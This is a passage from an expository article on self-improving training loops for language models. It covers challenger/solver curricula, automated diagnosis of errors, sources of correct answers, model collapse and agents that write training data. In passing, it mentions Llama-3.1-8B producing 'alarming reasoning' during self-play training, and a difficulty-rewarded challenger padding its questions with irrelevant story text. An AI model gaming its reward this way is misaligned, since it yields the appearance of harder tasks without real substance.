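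One successful example came from the agent Kimi K3. The original task was to find an email from an upset customer and post an alert about it, which the target model did in all six attempts. Kimi K3 wrote a replacement task that gave the model a set of overnight alerts from a monitoring system and asked it to list the critical incidents that were still open. The model had to notice which alerts had been cancelled by later messages, and it succeeded in two of six attempts.

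Such successes were rare. Each of five agents wrote two tasks for every original, and none scored above 0.20:

| Agent | Tasks in the difficulty range | Of those, passed the gate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 21.3% | 90.0% | 0.184 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.3% | 100.0% | 0.177 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 14.6% | 100.0% | 0.139 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.7% | 90.0% | 0.130 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25.0% | 41.7% | 0.097 |

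Difficulty was the main obstacle, since 75% to 85% of tasks missed the target range of one to four successes in six attempts. Chance explains a little of this, because a task with a true pass rate of 50% would miss the range one time in eight. Most of the misses must have other causes, and several possible ones appear in the records of the agents' work. An agent would add a subtle trap to a task and then explain it in the instructions to be fair, which made the task easy again. Or it would test a draft once, make a large change and submit the new version without testing it. Another system, Autodata, approaches the problem by comparing a weak solver with a strong one.

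Kimi K3's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541 when it had 180 minutes instead of 45. It also ran at its highest reasoning setting in the longer test, so time may not account for the whole improvement. The cost of a usable task hardly changed, at $12.62 compared with $11.88. Across all five agents in the shorter test, a usable task cost $4.81 to $27.69, well below the $200 to $2,000 that companies typically pay for a human-made one. Those figures leave out the cost of running the target model and the judge, and every agent had an existing task to work from. Even so, the gap is wide enough that a developer may be able to tolerate imprecise difficulty and discard as many as four tasks out of five.

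DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also the target model, so it was the only agent writing tasks for itself. It placed 12 of its 48 tasks in the range, the most of any agent but only two more than each of the next three, so any advantage in judging what it would find difficult seems to have been small. Seven of the 12 then failed the gate, leaving it with five usable tasks and the lowest score of any agent.

Luo and colleagues explain this as a shortcut, in which an agent keeps a new task about as difficult as the original by keeping it similar to the original. The gate then rejects tasks that leave nothing new to work out. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never wrote tasks for a different model in the benchmark, so it is unknown whether writing for itself made it more prone to this. It may just be worse at writing tasks than the other models. R-Zero and SOAR both use a copy of the solver as the challenger, but this small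 test gives no sign that a model has a useful advantage in writing problems for itself.

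## Diagnosing what the model gets wrong

A pass rate indicates whether the solver can learn from a problem, but not what the solver needs to learn. Choosing what to practise requires distinguishing between a wrong answer, the difficulty of the question and the cause of the error.

A single failed answer may be due to chance. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains*, studied AI systems that revise how they store and retrieve past conversations. When they reran one system without changing it, about a third of its failures became correct answers. A question's difficulty is its failure rate over many attempts, which averages out much of the chance. But difficulty doesn't identify the cause of a failure, which is the faulty step in the reasoning, such as dividing by a quantity that could be zero. A model may fail two questions with equal pass rates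 for unrelated reasons, and the same faulty step can spoil its answers in both algebra and geometry.

*Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model that had to find a constant *k* in the equation of an ellipse, using a circle that passes through the ellipse's two foci. The model reached the right equation, √(*k* − 1)/√*k* = 1/√*k*, whose solution is *k* = 2, but then made an algebra mistake and concluded that any *k* would work. It needed practice in solving equations, but more ellipse questions would mostly have given it practice in geometry. This diagnosis missed that the model had also swapped the ellipse's two axes at the start, a step the paper marks as correct.

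He and colleagues also tested whether targeting the causes of a model's failures improves training. They had GPT-4o-mini list the skills missing from the model's failed solutions, then fine-tuned the model on existing questions that use those skills. For comparison, they fine-tuned separate copies on equal amounts of data chosen in other ways. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 30.5 across several mathematics tests before fine-tuning. It averaged 33.3 after training on hard questions, 32.8 after training on questions similar to those it had failed, and 36.5 after training on questions matched to its missing skills, which often included basic algebra. The hard questions were chosen by the dataset's own difficulty ratings, so the experiment doesn't directly compare this method with a loop that measures the solver's pass rate. It does suggest that difficulty and topic are both poor guides to what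 a model should practise.

### DataEnvGym, an earlier form

*DataEnvGym* (Khan, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) is a test bed for AI teachers. GPT-4o reads a target model's mistakes and writes new training examples with answers. The software fine-tunes the target model on these examples, tests it again and sends the new mistakes back to GPT-4o. The cycle repeats for several rounds.

Averaged over mathematics, programming and questions about images, the target models gained 4.6 percentage points when the teacher, GPT-4o, was given a plain list of their errors and 1.1 points when it wasn't. Sorting the errors by skill first gave a gain of only 3.2 points, so an explicit diagnosis helped less than the plain list.

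Inaccurate skill labels may be part of the reason. When Khan and colleagues replaced model-inferred skills with human-written ones, the gain on the image questions rose from 4.0 to 8.8 points. The teacher's ability also mattered. The average gain fell from 4.6 points to 0.8 when the weaker GPT-4o-mini read the plain list.

Some later systems use feedback about a solver's failures without looking for their causes. *SwS* (2025) describes one that writes more problems on the topics the solver fails most often, by recombining concepts from the failed questions.

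### How DiagEvo works

A challenger that earns its reward for difficulty alone can make questions harder without aiming at any weakness. Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, ran such a challenger and found that its questions grew from an average of 46 words to 169, in some cases by adding story text that left the mathematics unchanged. Their system, DiagEvo, keeps R-Zero's challenger, solver and reward for questions that split the solver's answers. It adds a third model, the diagnostician, and a memory of error causes. A round goes as follows:

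1. The challenger writes questions, with no guidance in the first round. The solver answers each one 12 times to produce a pseudo-label, as in R-Zero.
2. A filter keeps a question if 25% to 75% of the answers match the pseudo-label and the pseudo-label has at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. Five votes against three pass, but five against four fail, because another 12 attempts could easily have produced a different winner.
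3. The solver trains on the remaining questions with GRPO, making eight new attempts at each.
4. The software pairs each attempt that disagrees with the pseudo-label with a saved solution that agrees with it. The diagnostician looks for the first step where the two differ and describes the weakness in 10 to 20 words, leaving out the question's own numbers. If the difference is only a copying or arithmetic slip, it records no cause.
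5. The diagnostician compares the cause with similar ones in the memory. Two descriptions count as the same cause if fixing one would also fix the other. A match adds one to that cause's failure count. A new cause enters the memory as Active, grouped with related causes under a broader skill.
6. When the solver's self-consistency on questions aimed at an Active cause averages 70% or more, the cause becomes Mastered and its count returns to zero. A new failure makes it Active again.

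The pairing in step 4 gives the diagnostician an example of what worked as well as what failed, which is probably important. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) reports that agents learning from failures alone could fix the failures they had seen but rarely did better on new tasks. Successful runs helped them much more.

The memory then sets the mix of questions for the next round. Some are free, meaning that the challenger writes them without guidance, and the rest each target an Active cause. If *F*₁ is the number of failures diagnosed in the first round and *F* is the number now counted under Active causes, then:

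share of free questions = 1 / (1 + *F* / (*k* × *F*₁))

Wei and colleagues set *k* to 0.5. Suppose the first round produces 600 failures, with 300, 200 and 100 from three causes. *F* equals *F*₁, so a third of the next questions are free. The rest are divided in proportion to the counts, so the three causes get 33%, 22% and 11% of all questions. If the solver then overcomes the largest cause and no new failures appear, *F* drops to 300 and the free share rises to half. As known weaknesses disappear, the challenger uses a larger share of its questions to look for unknown ones.

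### One weakness, from failure to Mastered

Wei and colleagues trace one cause of error through several rounds. The problem was to solve log₂(*x* − 1) + log₂(*x* − 5) = 3. Two of the solver's attempts derived the candidates *x* = 3 + 2√3 and *x* = 3 − 2√3. A logarithm is defined only for positive numbers, so *x* must be greater than 5, which rules out the second candidate. Only the attempt that agreed with the pseudo-label checked this. The diagnostician recorded the cause as failing to check candidate solutions against the original restrictions after an algebraic step.

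In the next round, the challenger combined this Active cause with a Mastered one from the same skill group, which was using an inequality to find a minimum without checking that any allowed input reaches it. The new question defined, for *x* > 2,

*F*(*x*) = √((*x* − 2)/(*x* + 1)) + √((*x* + 1)/(*x* − 2))

and asked for the greatest lower bound of *F* plus the number of inputs that reach it. The two terms are reciprocals, so their sum is at least 2, and it equals 2 only if both are 1. That would require *x* − 2 to equal *x* + 1, which is impossible. The bound is therefore 2, no input reaches it, and the answer is 2. A solver that assumed one input reaches the bound would answer 3. There is no logarithm in this question, but it calls for the same habit of checking.

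A later problem was to find the sum of the real solutions to √(*x* + 6) = *x*. Squaring both sides gives the candidates 3 and −2, and in an early response the model added them to get 1. In a later round, it checked both in the original equation, rejected −2 and answered 3. Over the same period, average self-consistency on questions aimed at this cause rose from 48.2% to 65.6% and then to 75.0%, and the system marked the cause Mastered.

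### Results on Qwen3-8B

Wei and colleagues tested DiagEvo on three base models, and all three improved. For Qwen3-8B-Base, they also removed parts of the system one at a time. The table gives average accuracy across five mathematics tests.

| Version | Mathematics average |
|---|---|
| Before training | 63.4% |
| R-Zero | 67.8% |
| DiagEvo with an untrained challenger | 68.5% |
| DiagEvo with free questions only | 69.5% |
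| DiagEvo with targeted questions only | 70.1% |
| DiagEvo with no change from Active to Mastered | 70.1% |
| DiagEvo without the rule on close votes | 70.9% |
| Full DiagEvo | 72.3% |

The full system beat R-Zero by 4.5 points. A version that used only free questions, with no guidance from the memory, beat it by 1.7 points, so the memory accounts for the other 2.8. The training questions were all mathematical, but the average on four general reasoning tests also rose, from 33.2% to 38.8%.

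These comparisons show that the memory helps, but not that its diagnoses are right. Wei and colleagues report no check of the named causes against human judgment. They also didn't test the challenger with causes unrelated to the solver's failures. Any list of specific weaknesses might make a challenger's questions more varied, and that alone could explain part of the gain. A run with shuffled or invented causes would show how much.

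DiagEvo delayed the decline seen in R-Zero but did not prevent it. The mathematics average rose for five rounds to 72.3%, then slipped to 72.0% and 71.4%. With free questions only, the average peaked at 69.5% in the third round and fell to 68.0% by the seventh. The researchers used 600 questions with known answers to choose which round's model to report, so the system still relied on human-labelled data to decide when to stop.

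The pseudo-labels also became less accurate. Each round, people verified the answers to 200 generated questions. In a version with neither the memory nor the rule on close votes, the share of correct pseudo-labels fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth. On the same fifth-round questions, adding the memory raised the share to 72%, and adding the rule as well raised it to 75%. The questions were new each round and got harder, so the fall doesn't mean the solver became worse at mathematics.

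### What "Mastered" means, and who makes the diagnosis

The system marks a cause as Mastered when the solver's answers agree with each other, but nothing in the loop checks that they are correct. Suppose the solver is asked for the sum of the solutions to √(*x* + 6) = *x* and nearly always forgets to reject −2. Most of its answers would be 1, so the pseudo-label would be 1 and self-consistency would be high. An attempt that rejected −2 and answered 3 would count as a failure. If the solver made the same mistake on similar questions, the system would mark the cause as Mastered while the weakness was at its worst. Self-consistency can also rise because the challenger writes new questions every round and the latest ones happen to be easier.

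Wrong pseudo-labels also affect the diagnosis. If a quarter of them are wrong, then for those questions the solution used as the good example has a wrong answer. To allow for this, Wei and colleagues tell the diagnostician that the reference answer may be wrong and ask it only to explain the difference. The solver's reward still depends on matching that answer.

The diagnostician is a separate, frozen model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. It has half as many weights as the solver, but unlike the solver's base model, it had already been trained to follow instructions. Replacing it with a 235-billion-weight version raised the mathematics average by only one point, to 73.3%. In DataEnvGym, by contrast, using a weaker teacher eliminated most of the gain, perhaps because that teacher also had to write the problems and answers.

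The method adds little training time when the diagnostician is small. Diagnosis and memory upkeep took 5.7% of the total. But all three diagnosticians that Wei and colleagues tried were outside models, so the experiment doesn't show that a solver could diagnose itself. The diagnostician, like GPT-5-mini in Question-begets-Question, doesn't improve along with the solver.

### TRACE: diagnosing failures on existing tasks

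DiagEvo finds weaknesses on questions that its own challenger wrote. *TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from existing tasks with a reliable check, such as handling an airline customer's request. A language model reads an agent's successful and failed runs and lists the capabilities that the tasks require. It then rereads every run and marks whether each capability was necessary and whether the agent used it.

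TRACE keeps a candidate weakness only if it appears in at least 10% of failed runs and is at least 20 percentage points more common in failed runs than in successful ones. Suppose an agent skips an eligibility check in 50% of the failed runs that need one and in 45% of the successful ones. The gap is only five points, so skipping the check probably isn't what makes runs fail, and TRACE ignores it.

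One weakness that met both conditions was abandoning a request partway through. When a customer asked an agent to cancel two reservations and change a third, the agent cancelled the first and signed off. For each such weakness, another model writes a program that generates practice tasks and checks the results. The agent trains on each set of tasks with GRPO, storing the changes in a separate add-on to its weights. A small network then learns which add-on to use for each token.

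This method raised Qwen3-30B-A3B from 32.9% to 48.2% on τ²-Bench, a customer service test, and from 26% to 41% on SWE-bench Verified. Reinforcement learning directly on the customer service tasks reached 37.8%. Much of the advantage seems to come from the separate add-ons rather than from the diagnosis. When Kang and colleagues trained a single add-on using all the practice tasks together, it reached 40.9%, only about five more tasks out of 164 than direct training.

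A program checks each practice task, so an agent can't appear to have fixed a weakness by making the same mistake consistently. However, TRACE needs existing tasks to start from, and Kang and colleagues describe a single pass rather than a curriculum loop.

### How reliable automated diagnosis is

Language models are often poor at finding where a long attempt went wrong. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that models given a full record of an agent's work identified the decisive step only 2% to 4% of the time, and the type of failure about 18% to 21% of the time. A more structured method raised these figures to 28% to 31% and 42% to 46%, respectively. DiagEvo's task is easier because its solutions are short and the diagnostician can compare two of them. Even on short solutions, a model that can solve a problem may pick the wrong step as the first error in someone else's answer, as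 examples in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) show.

Misdiagnosing failures can waste most of the work in an improvement loop. Fang and colleagues traced failures in memory systems to the stage that caused most of them, then checked whether each proposed revision addressed that stage. In one system, 56 of 67 revisions did not. Across two systems, revisions aimed at the right stage raised the score in 17 of 28 cases, compared with 1 of 42 for the others. The revisions changed software settings and instructions rather than a model's weights, so these results may not carry over to training.

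One remedy is to test a diagnosis before acting on it. In *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026), a paper on navigation agents, a language model compares a few successes and failures and proposes a measurable weakness. The system then checks whether that weakness predicts failure across all the recorded runs, and discards it if it doesn't. TRACE's 20-point gap serves a similar purpose. DiagEvo has no equivalent check, so a single pair of solutions can be enough for a cause to enter its memory and start to shape the next round's questions.

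## Where the correct answers come from

DiagEvo treated the answers its solver voted for as correct, but those votes became less accurate over the rounds. Other loops get their answers from other sources. The table ranks the main sources from most to least dependable, based on how hard it is for the solver's mistakes to pass as correct.

| Source | What makes an answer count as correct | Main weakness |
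|---|---|---|
| Running a program | The computer works it out | Covers only questions that code can settle |
| People | An expert wrote or checked it | Slow and expensive, and reviewers miss errors |
| Documents | It appears in a text the solver can't see | The text may be wrong, or the challenger may misread it |
| A stronger model | That model gave it | The solver learns that model's errors, and the strongest model has no stronger one to ask |
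| The solver's own critiques | The solver accepts it when asked to check it | Weak models judge little better than chance |
| The solver's own votes | Most of the solver's attempts agree on it | A consistent mistake counts as correct |

The ranking is rough. People are the only source that covers every subject, and votes can be more reliable than critiques when the solver is a poor judge.

### Absolute Zero: answers from running code

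Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use one model as both challenger and solver and let a Python interpreter decide what is correct. Each task combines a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. The solver sees part of this and has to work out the rest:

- In deduction tasks, it sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction tasks, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that would produce it. Any input that works is correct.
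- In induction tasks, it sees several inputs with their outputs, plus a short description, and writes the program. The interpreter then tests that program on inputs the solver hasn't seen.

A round goes as follows:

1. The model reads a few of its earlier tasks and writes a different one. The researchers supplied only one program to start from, which returns its input unchanged.
2. The interpreter runs the new program. The task survives if the program runs without errors, avoids a list of risky software packages and gives the same output twice.
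3. The model attempts the task several times, and the interpreter checks each attempt.
4. Training rewards the model for correct solutions and, separately, for writing useful tasks. The reward for a task is 1 minus its pass rate, so a task with a 10% pass rate earns 0.9. Tasks that the model always or never solves earn nothing.

Training Qwen2.5-7B-Coder this way raised its average score across coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-curated data, which used 57,000 mathematics problems, averaged 48.6 on the same tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although this training used only code.

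That comparison mixes two starting points, because the model that scored 48.6 started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. Absolute Zero scored 46.8 when it started from the general-purpose model too. Among models that started from the coding version, the best one trained on human-curated data scored 44.3, compared with Absolute Zero's 50.4. Training on tasks checked by an interpreter can therefore compete with training on human-curated data, but which scores higher depends on the starting model.

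The coding models' gains grew with size, from 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model to 13.2 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points and also produced some alarming reasoning during training.

An interpreter guarantees that the answers are correct, but not that the problems are useful for training. The variety of tasks mattered more than training the challenger. Starting from the general-purpose model, the average fell from 46.8 to 45.4 when Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, and to 43.3 when they used only deduction tasks.

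### SPICE: answers from documents

Most questions have no program that can settle them. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, take questions and answers from 20,000 web documents instead. They argue that a challenger and solver with the same knowledge can't surprise each other, so they give the challenger something the solver lacks:

1. The model, acting as challenger, reads a passage and writes a question with an answer drawn from it. The question is either multiple-choice or has a short answer, such as a number.
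2. The same model, acting as solver, attempts the question eight times without seeing the passage.
3. The challenger's reward is highest, at 1, when half of the attempts match the answer. It is about 0.8 when two of the eight match and 0.04 when none do. An invalid question costs 0.1.
4. Training updates the model in both roles.

One passage gives the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the challenger wrote a question whose answer was the Moon's diameter. Later, it used the same passage to write a problem about an alien planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse. The problem gave the moon's size and distance and the star's size, and the solver had to use proportions to find the star's distance. The option nearest the result was the Earth–Sun distance from the passage.

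Liu, Jin and colleagues also reran competing methods on the same models. The scores are averages over eleven tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

| Training | Source of answers | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.8 | 43.0 |
| R-Zero | The solver's votes | 39.5 | 46.3 |
| Absolute Zero | Running code | 40.7 | 46.5 |
| Questions from a fixed 32-billion-weight model | A stronger model | 43.0 | 45.6 |
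| SPICE | Documents | 44.9 | 48.7 |

These methods differ in more than the source of their answers. For example, Absolute Zero practises only on code, while SPICE's documents cover many of the subjects in the tests. Removing the documents from SPICE gives a cleaner comparison, and this lowered the smaller model's score from 43.9 to 40.7. The choice of documents also mattered. The model averaged 53.4 on mathematics and 29.8 on general reasoning with only mathematical documents, compared with 44.4 and 37.0 with only general documents.

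The exact margins need an independent check. For another model, OctoThinker-8B, SPICE's score equals the best competing score to the decimal on seven of the eleven tests, which would be an unlikely coincidence. SPICE also has no separate check that an answer follows from its question. If the challenger misreads a passage, the solver gets its reward for repeating the misreading.

### The generation–verification gap

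A loop without an outside source of answers can still work if the solver is better at checking answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this difference into a number. Let the model answer many questions, have a verifier decide which answers to keep, and compare:

gap = accuracy of the kept answers − accuracy of all the answers

Suppose 40 of a model's 100 answers are right. The model checks its own work and accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so it keeps 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones. The kept answers are 64% accurate, up from 40%, so the gap is 24 points. If the model accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the kept answers would still be 40% accurate and the gap would be zero, however strict the checking was.

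The gap limits what a round can achieve because training teaches the model to imitate the kept answers. If it imitates them perfectly, its accuracy on similar questions rises to theirs:

next accuracy ≈ current accuracy + gap

In the example, the next model would be 64% accurate. If its checking stayed as good, another round would take it to about 83%. But training removes the wrong answers that the verifier can recognise, so the remaining mistakes are increasingly ones it accepts, and the gap shrinks. Song and colleagues found that the gap fell to almost nothing within a few rounds, just as quickly in larger models, and that the answers became less varied.

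A perfect verifier doesn't have this problem. It keeps only correct answers, so the gap between those answers and the model's average answer lasts until the model stops making mistakes. Until then, training stalls only if the model gets nothing right and the verifier has nothing to keep. This is why a code interpreter can keep a model improving for longer than the model's own judgment can.

The size of the gap depends on the model. On mathematics problems, Song and colleagues found that nearly every checking method they tried produced no useful gap in Llama-2-7B or in small models such as Qwen2-0.5B. With some of these methods, the gap, measured as a share of the room left for improvement, grew steadily with pretraining compute.

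Whether an answer is easier to check than to produce also depends on the subject. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates three cases. Some computations, such as finding a route through a maze, are easier to check than to carry out. People and models can often recognise good writing that they couldn't produce, and a fact can be easier to recognise than to recall.

The researchers taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could state them, and the gap usually closed with more training. When the researchers changed the facts and trained the models on the new versions, the models gave the new answers but still accepted the old ones as correct. A training loop that relies on a model's own judgment could therefore let outdated answers through.

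### A closed loop on logic puzzles

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the benefit of training on correct answers a model can get from its own judgment instead. It uses Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who is who from their statements. The puzzles came from an existing dataset, but the model supplied everything else it trained on.

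In the basic method, Google's Gemma 3 writes eight solutions to each puzzle and judges each one 16 times. Solutions it accepts at least 60% of the time become good examples, and those it rejects at least that often become bad ones. Training makes the good examples more likely relative to the bad. In a second method, the model criticises and rewrites a solution for up to four rounds, then trains on pairs of rejected solutions and accepted revisions.

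The table compares the best self-supervised result with training on true answers. In the curriculum, the model trained on puzzles with two or three people, then on ones with four or five. All the tests used puzzles with two to eight people.

| Model and method | Before | Own judgment | True answers | Share of the gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, judging | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% | 13% |
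| Gemma 3 4B, revising | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 4B, judging with a curriculum | 31.0% | 44.8% | 53.3% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 12B, revising | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% | 87% |

The smallest model had almost no skill to build on, either at solving the puzzles or at judging solutions. A puzzle with *n* people has 2ⁿ possible answers, so random guessing would score about 7% on this test, and the model scored 7.8%. Given 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, it accepted 16 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones.

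The 4-billion-weight model accepted 26 right solutions and 21 wrong ones, so its kept solutions would be 55% accurate, a gap of only five points. After one round of training, it accepted 31 right and 9 wrong, which raises the accuracy to 78%. The model had become better at judging solutions as well as producing them, which may be why later rounds still helped.

True answers helped most on the harder puzzles. When the 4-billion-weight model trained on its own judgments for the easy puzzles and true answers for the harder ones, it scored 53.3%, the same as with true answers throughout. With true answers for the easy puzzles and its own judgments for the harder ones, it scored at most 48.0%. A developer with a limited supply of checked answers might do best to save them for problems the model can't yet judge.

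The 12-billion-weight result is encouraging, but true answers added only 6.1 points there, so there was little gain to lose by doing without them. The basic method didn't come as close, at 51.1%. On real mathematics questions, many without a simple checkable answer, the same approach raised the 4-billion-weight model's score on the MATH500 test only from 75.8% to 77.4%. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't reliably tell sound reasoning from merely plausible reasoning, though they didn't isolate the cause.

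### Model collapse and its remedies

An older worry about self-made training data is model collapse. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that when each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output, rare content disappears first and quality then declines. In the basic version of their experiment, they replaced human text with generated text and didn't check whether the generated text was correct.

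Later work found several remedies, which Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*. Developers can keep the original data, control how much generated data they mix in, and filter out bad examples with a reliable verifier. Curriculum loops usually filter their data, so collapse in its original form is less of a threat to them.

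The same paper shows that keeping real data isn't always enough. Lee and colleagues trained a small model on correct sums of numbers with up to ten digits. In each round, the model answered sums one digit longer, and its answers joined the training data. Although the correct sums stayed in the training data, performance collapsed within ten rounds. Wrong answers in one round produced more wrong answers in the next, which the researchers call an error avalanche. The model also memorised its mistakes, doing worse on those sums as training went on.

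A simple filter prevented the collapse. Many wrong answers were missing digits, so the researchers discarded any answer noticeably shorter than the longest in its batch. With this filter, the model stayed more than 98% accurate on numbers up to 70 digits long.

For multiplication, they trained five models separately and kept an answer only if at least four agreed on it. When multiplying a five-digit number by a six-digit number, the models averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the kept answers were correct. Agreement among separately trained models is more informative than agreement among one model's answers, which R-Zero uses, because separately trained models are less likely to make the same mistake.

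### Whether a closed loop can add information

A more basic objection is that a closed loop has nothing new to learn from. According to the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, processing data can't increase the information it carries about anything else. If a loop computes its problems, answers and votes from the model's weights alone, they can't contain more information about the world than the weights did.

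Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, describe a similar result for single pieces of data. The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*) of some data *x* is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Applying a program *f* to the data can add little more than the length of *f*:

*K*(*f*(*x*)) ≤ *K*(*x*) + *K*(*f*) + a constant

Both results are correct, but they would imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing. It started with the rules of the game and a short training program, and ended with superhuman play and megabytes of learned weights. Finzi and colleagues explain that these measures are defined for an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out the best move in every chess position from the rules alone. A real player has limited computing power, so the results of that computation are worth learning from.

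They propose a measure called epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. In one experiment, they trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 updates, each of which sets a cell according to its own state and its two neighbours'. They tried three update rules, all equally short and equally cheap to run:

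- Rule 15 produced a simple pattern that the model learned quickly, leaving little else to learn.
- Rule 30 produced output that looked random to the model, which made no progress.
- Rule 54 produced complex but partly predictable patterns, and the model kept improving.

Computation can therefore create something to learn, but some computations create much more than others. Likewise, a challenger can put the same effort into a trivial question, a hopeless one or a useful one. Epiplexity doesn't measure whether the learnable structure is useful for a particular task, so a loop could still teach a model a great deal that has no practical use.

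In the addition experiments, a language model architecture benefited from this kind of computation. In one version, Lee and colleagues wrote the numbers backwards so the model could work from the last digit and carry as it went. They trained it on two million correct sums of up to 16 digits, then had it answer 50,000 longer sums in each round and train on its own unfiltered answers. It became almost perfect at adding 100-digit numbers, although the researchers supplied no answers to sums longer than 16 digits.

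The ICML 2025 abstract describes this as going from 10-digit to 100-digit addition. In the detailed results, the run that reached 100 digits started from 16, while the run that started from 10 used ordinary addition and reached about 75.

Imitating answers to 20-digit sums also made the model better at 21-digit sums. The simple version of the generation–verification gap doesn't explain this, because imitation should only make a model as good as those answers on 20-digit sums. Each round produced mostly correct answers to slightly harder problems, which became the next round's training data.

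The model still depended on the researchers, who wrote the sums, decided how quickly to lengthen them and supplied the first correct answers. Those answers already contained the rule for addition, which the model learned to apply to longer numbers in later rounds.

The information argument therefore holds for facts but not for consequences. A model can work out what follows from rules it knows, but it can't learn who won yesterday's election by practising on its own problems. To learn new facts, it needs documents, experiments or people. Checking its own answers doesn't help either, since a model that has seen too little about a fact can neither state it nor recognise it. When Davidson and colleagues asked leading models about past lottery numbers, which few websites repeat, the models never became reliable at both stating and recognising them for any year from 2002 to 2024.

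### New abilities or latent ones

Even when a loop raises a model's scores, it may only be bringing out abilities the model already had. A model that solves a problem once in 20 attempts has some ability to solve it, and training can make that success routine. Qi and colleagues conclude that this is mostly what happened in their experiments. Over three rounds, the 4-billion-weight model's single-attempt accuracy on the puzzles rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, but the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%.

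The puzzles are a poor test of this because a model can solve many of them by luck. Random guessing would solve about 60% of them within 32 attempts. MATH500 is a better test because most of its answers are hard to guess. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 75.8% to 78.3%, while the share of problems solved within 32 attempts rose only from 93.8% to 94.0%. This fits the same conclusion, but the model was already close to the maximum score and the training had little effect.

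Neither test includes a model trained on true answers. If the share of problems such a model solved within 32 attempts had also stayed flat, the limit would lie in the training method or the problems, whereas a rise would mean that the self-made answers caused the limit.

Other results suggest that models can gain new abilities. SOAR roughly doubled the share of very hard mathematics problems that its solver could solve within 32 attempts, although it relied on known answers to score its challenger. The addition model is a clearer case, because a model that can add numbers only slightly longer than those in its training examples will almost never write a correct 100-digit sum by chance, however many attempts it makes. The result could still be called an old skill applied to longer problems, and addition is much simpler than the skills developers want.

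A convincing test would use new problems whose answers are hard to guess and give the original model thousands of attempts at each. If the original model eventually solves the problems that the trained model solves in a few attempts, the loop has mainly made an existing ability more reliable. If the trained model still solves more problems as the number of attempts grows, the loop has probably taught it something new. The original model should also get as much computing power as the loop used in training, because otherwise an apparent new ability might only reflect a longer search. Running the same test on a model trained with true answers would show how much the source of the answers matters.

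## AI agents that design training data for other models

To avoid the limits of a closed loop, a developer can have a researcher agent write the problems instead of the solver. A researcher agent is an AI agent that designs training data or whole training runs for a separate target model. It is usually more capable than the target model. It does roughly what a person on a data team does, and revises its plan when the next scores come in.

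In DataEnvGym, an early example, GPT-4o wrote training data for weaker models. Newer agents can also search for source material, write programs that produce data, and decide which earlier attempt to build on. But the agent, such as GPT-5-mini in Question-begets-Question, doesn't improve along with the model it writes data for.

### Autodata: separating a weak solver from a strong one

*Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent, built at Meta. A main agent directs a challenger, which writes questions, and a judge, which scores the answers. All three are instances of Kimi-K2.6. Two solvers from the same model family attempt each question. The weak one is Qwen3.5-4B, the model to be trained, and the strong one has 397 billion weights. If the strong solver does well and the weak one doesn't, the question is probably sound and the weak solver can probably learn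 from it.

The first test used computer science papers. Questions about research rarely have one checkable answer, so the challenger also writes a rubric, a weighted list of points that a good answer should contain. A score of 0.5 means that an answer earned half the available weight. The agent works through each paper as follows:

1. The challenger writes some background, a question, a reference answer and a rubric.
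2. A quality check rejects the question if, for example, the background gives away the answer.
3. The weak solver answers three times. If it averages below 0.5, the strong solver also answers three times.
4. The main agent accepts the question if the strong solver averages at least 0.65 and leads by at least 0.20.
5. Otherwise, the main agent explains the problem to the challenger, which tries a different angle on the same paper.

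When Kimi-K2.6 wrote questions in one pass, without this loop, they were too easy. The weak solver averaged 0.68 and the strong one 0.70. The loop widened the gap from 0.02 to 0.31, though the acceptance rule guarantees part of that increase by rejecting any question with a gap below 0.20. An accepted question needed 6.6 rounds on average, and 80% of the failed rounds failed because the weak solver did too well. The challenger's first attempt usually asked for a general summary, while later ones asked about a particular step in an algorithm or a particular result.

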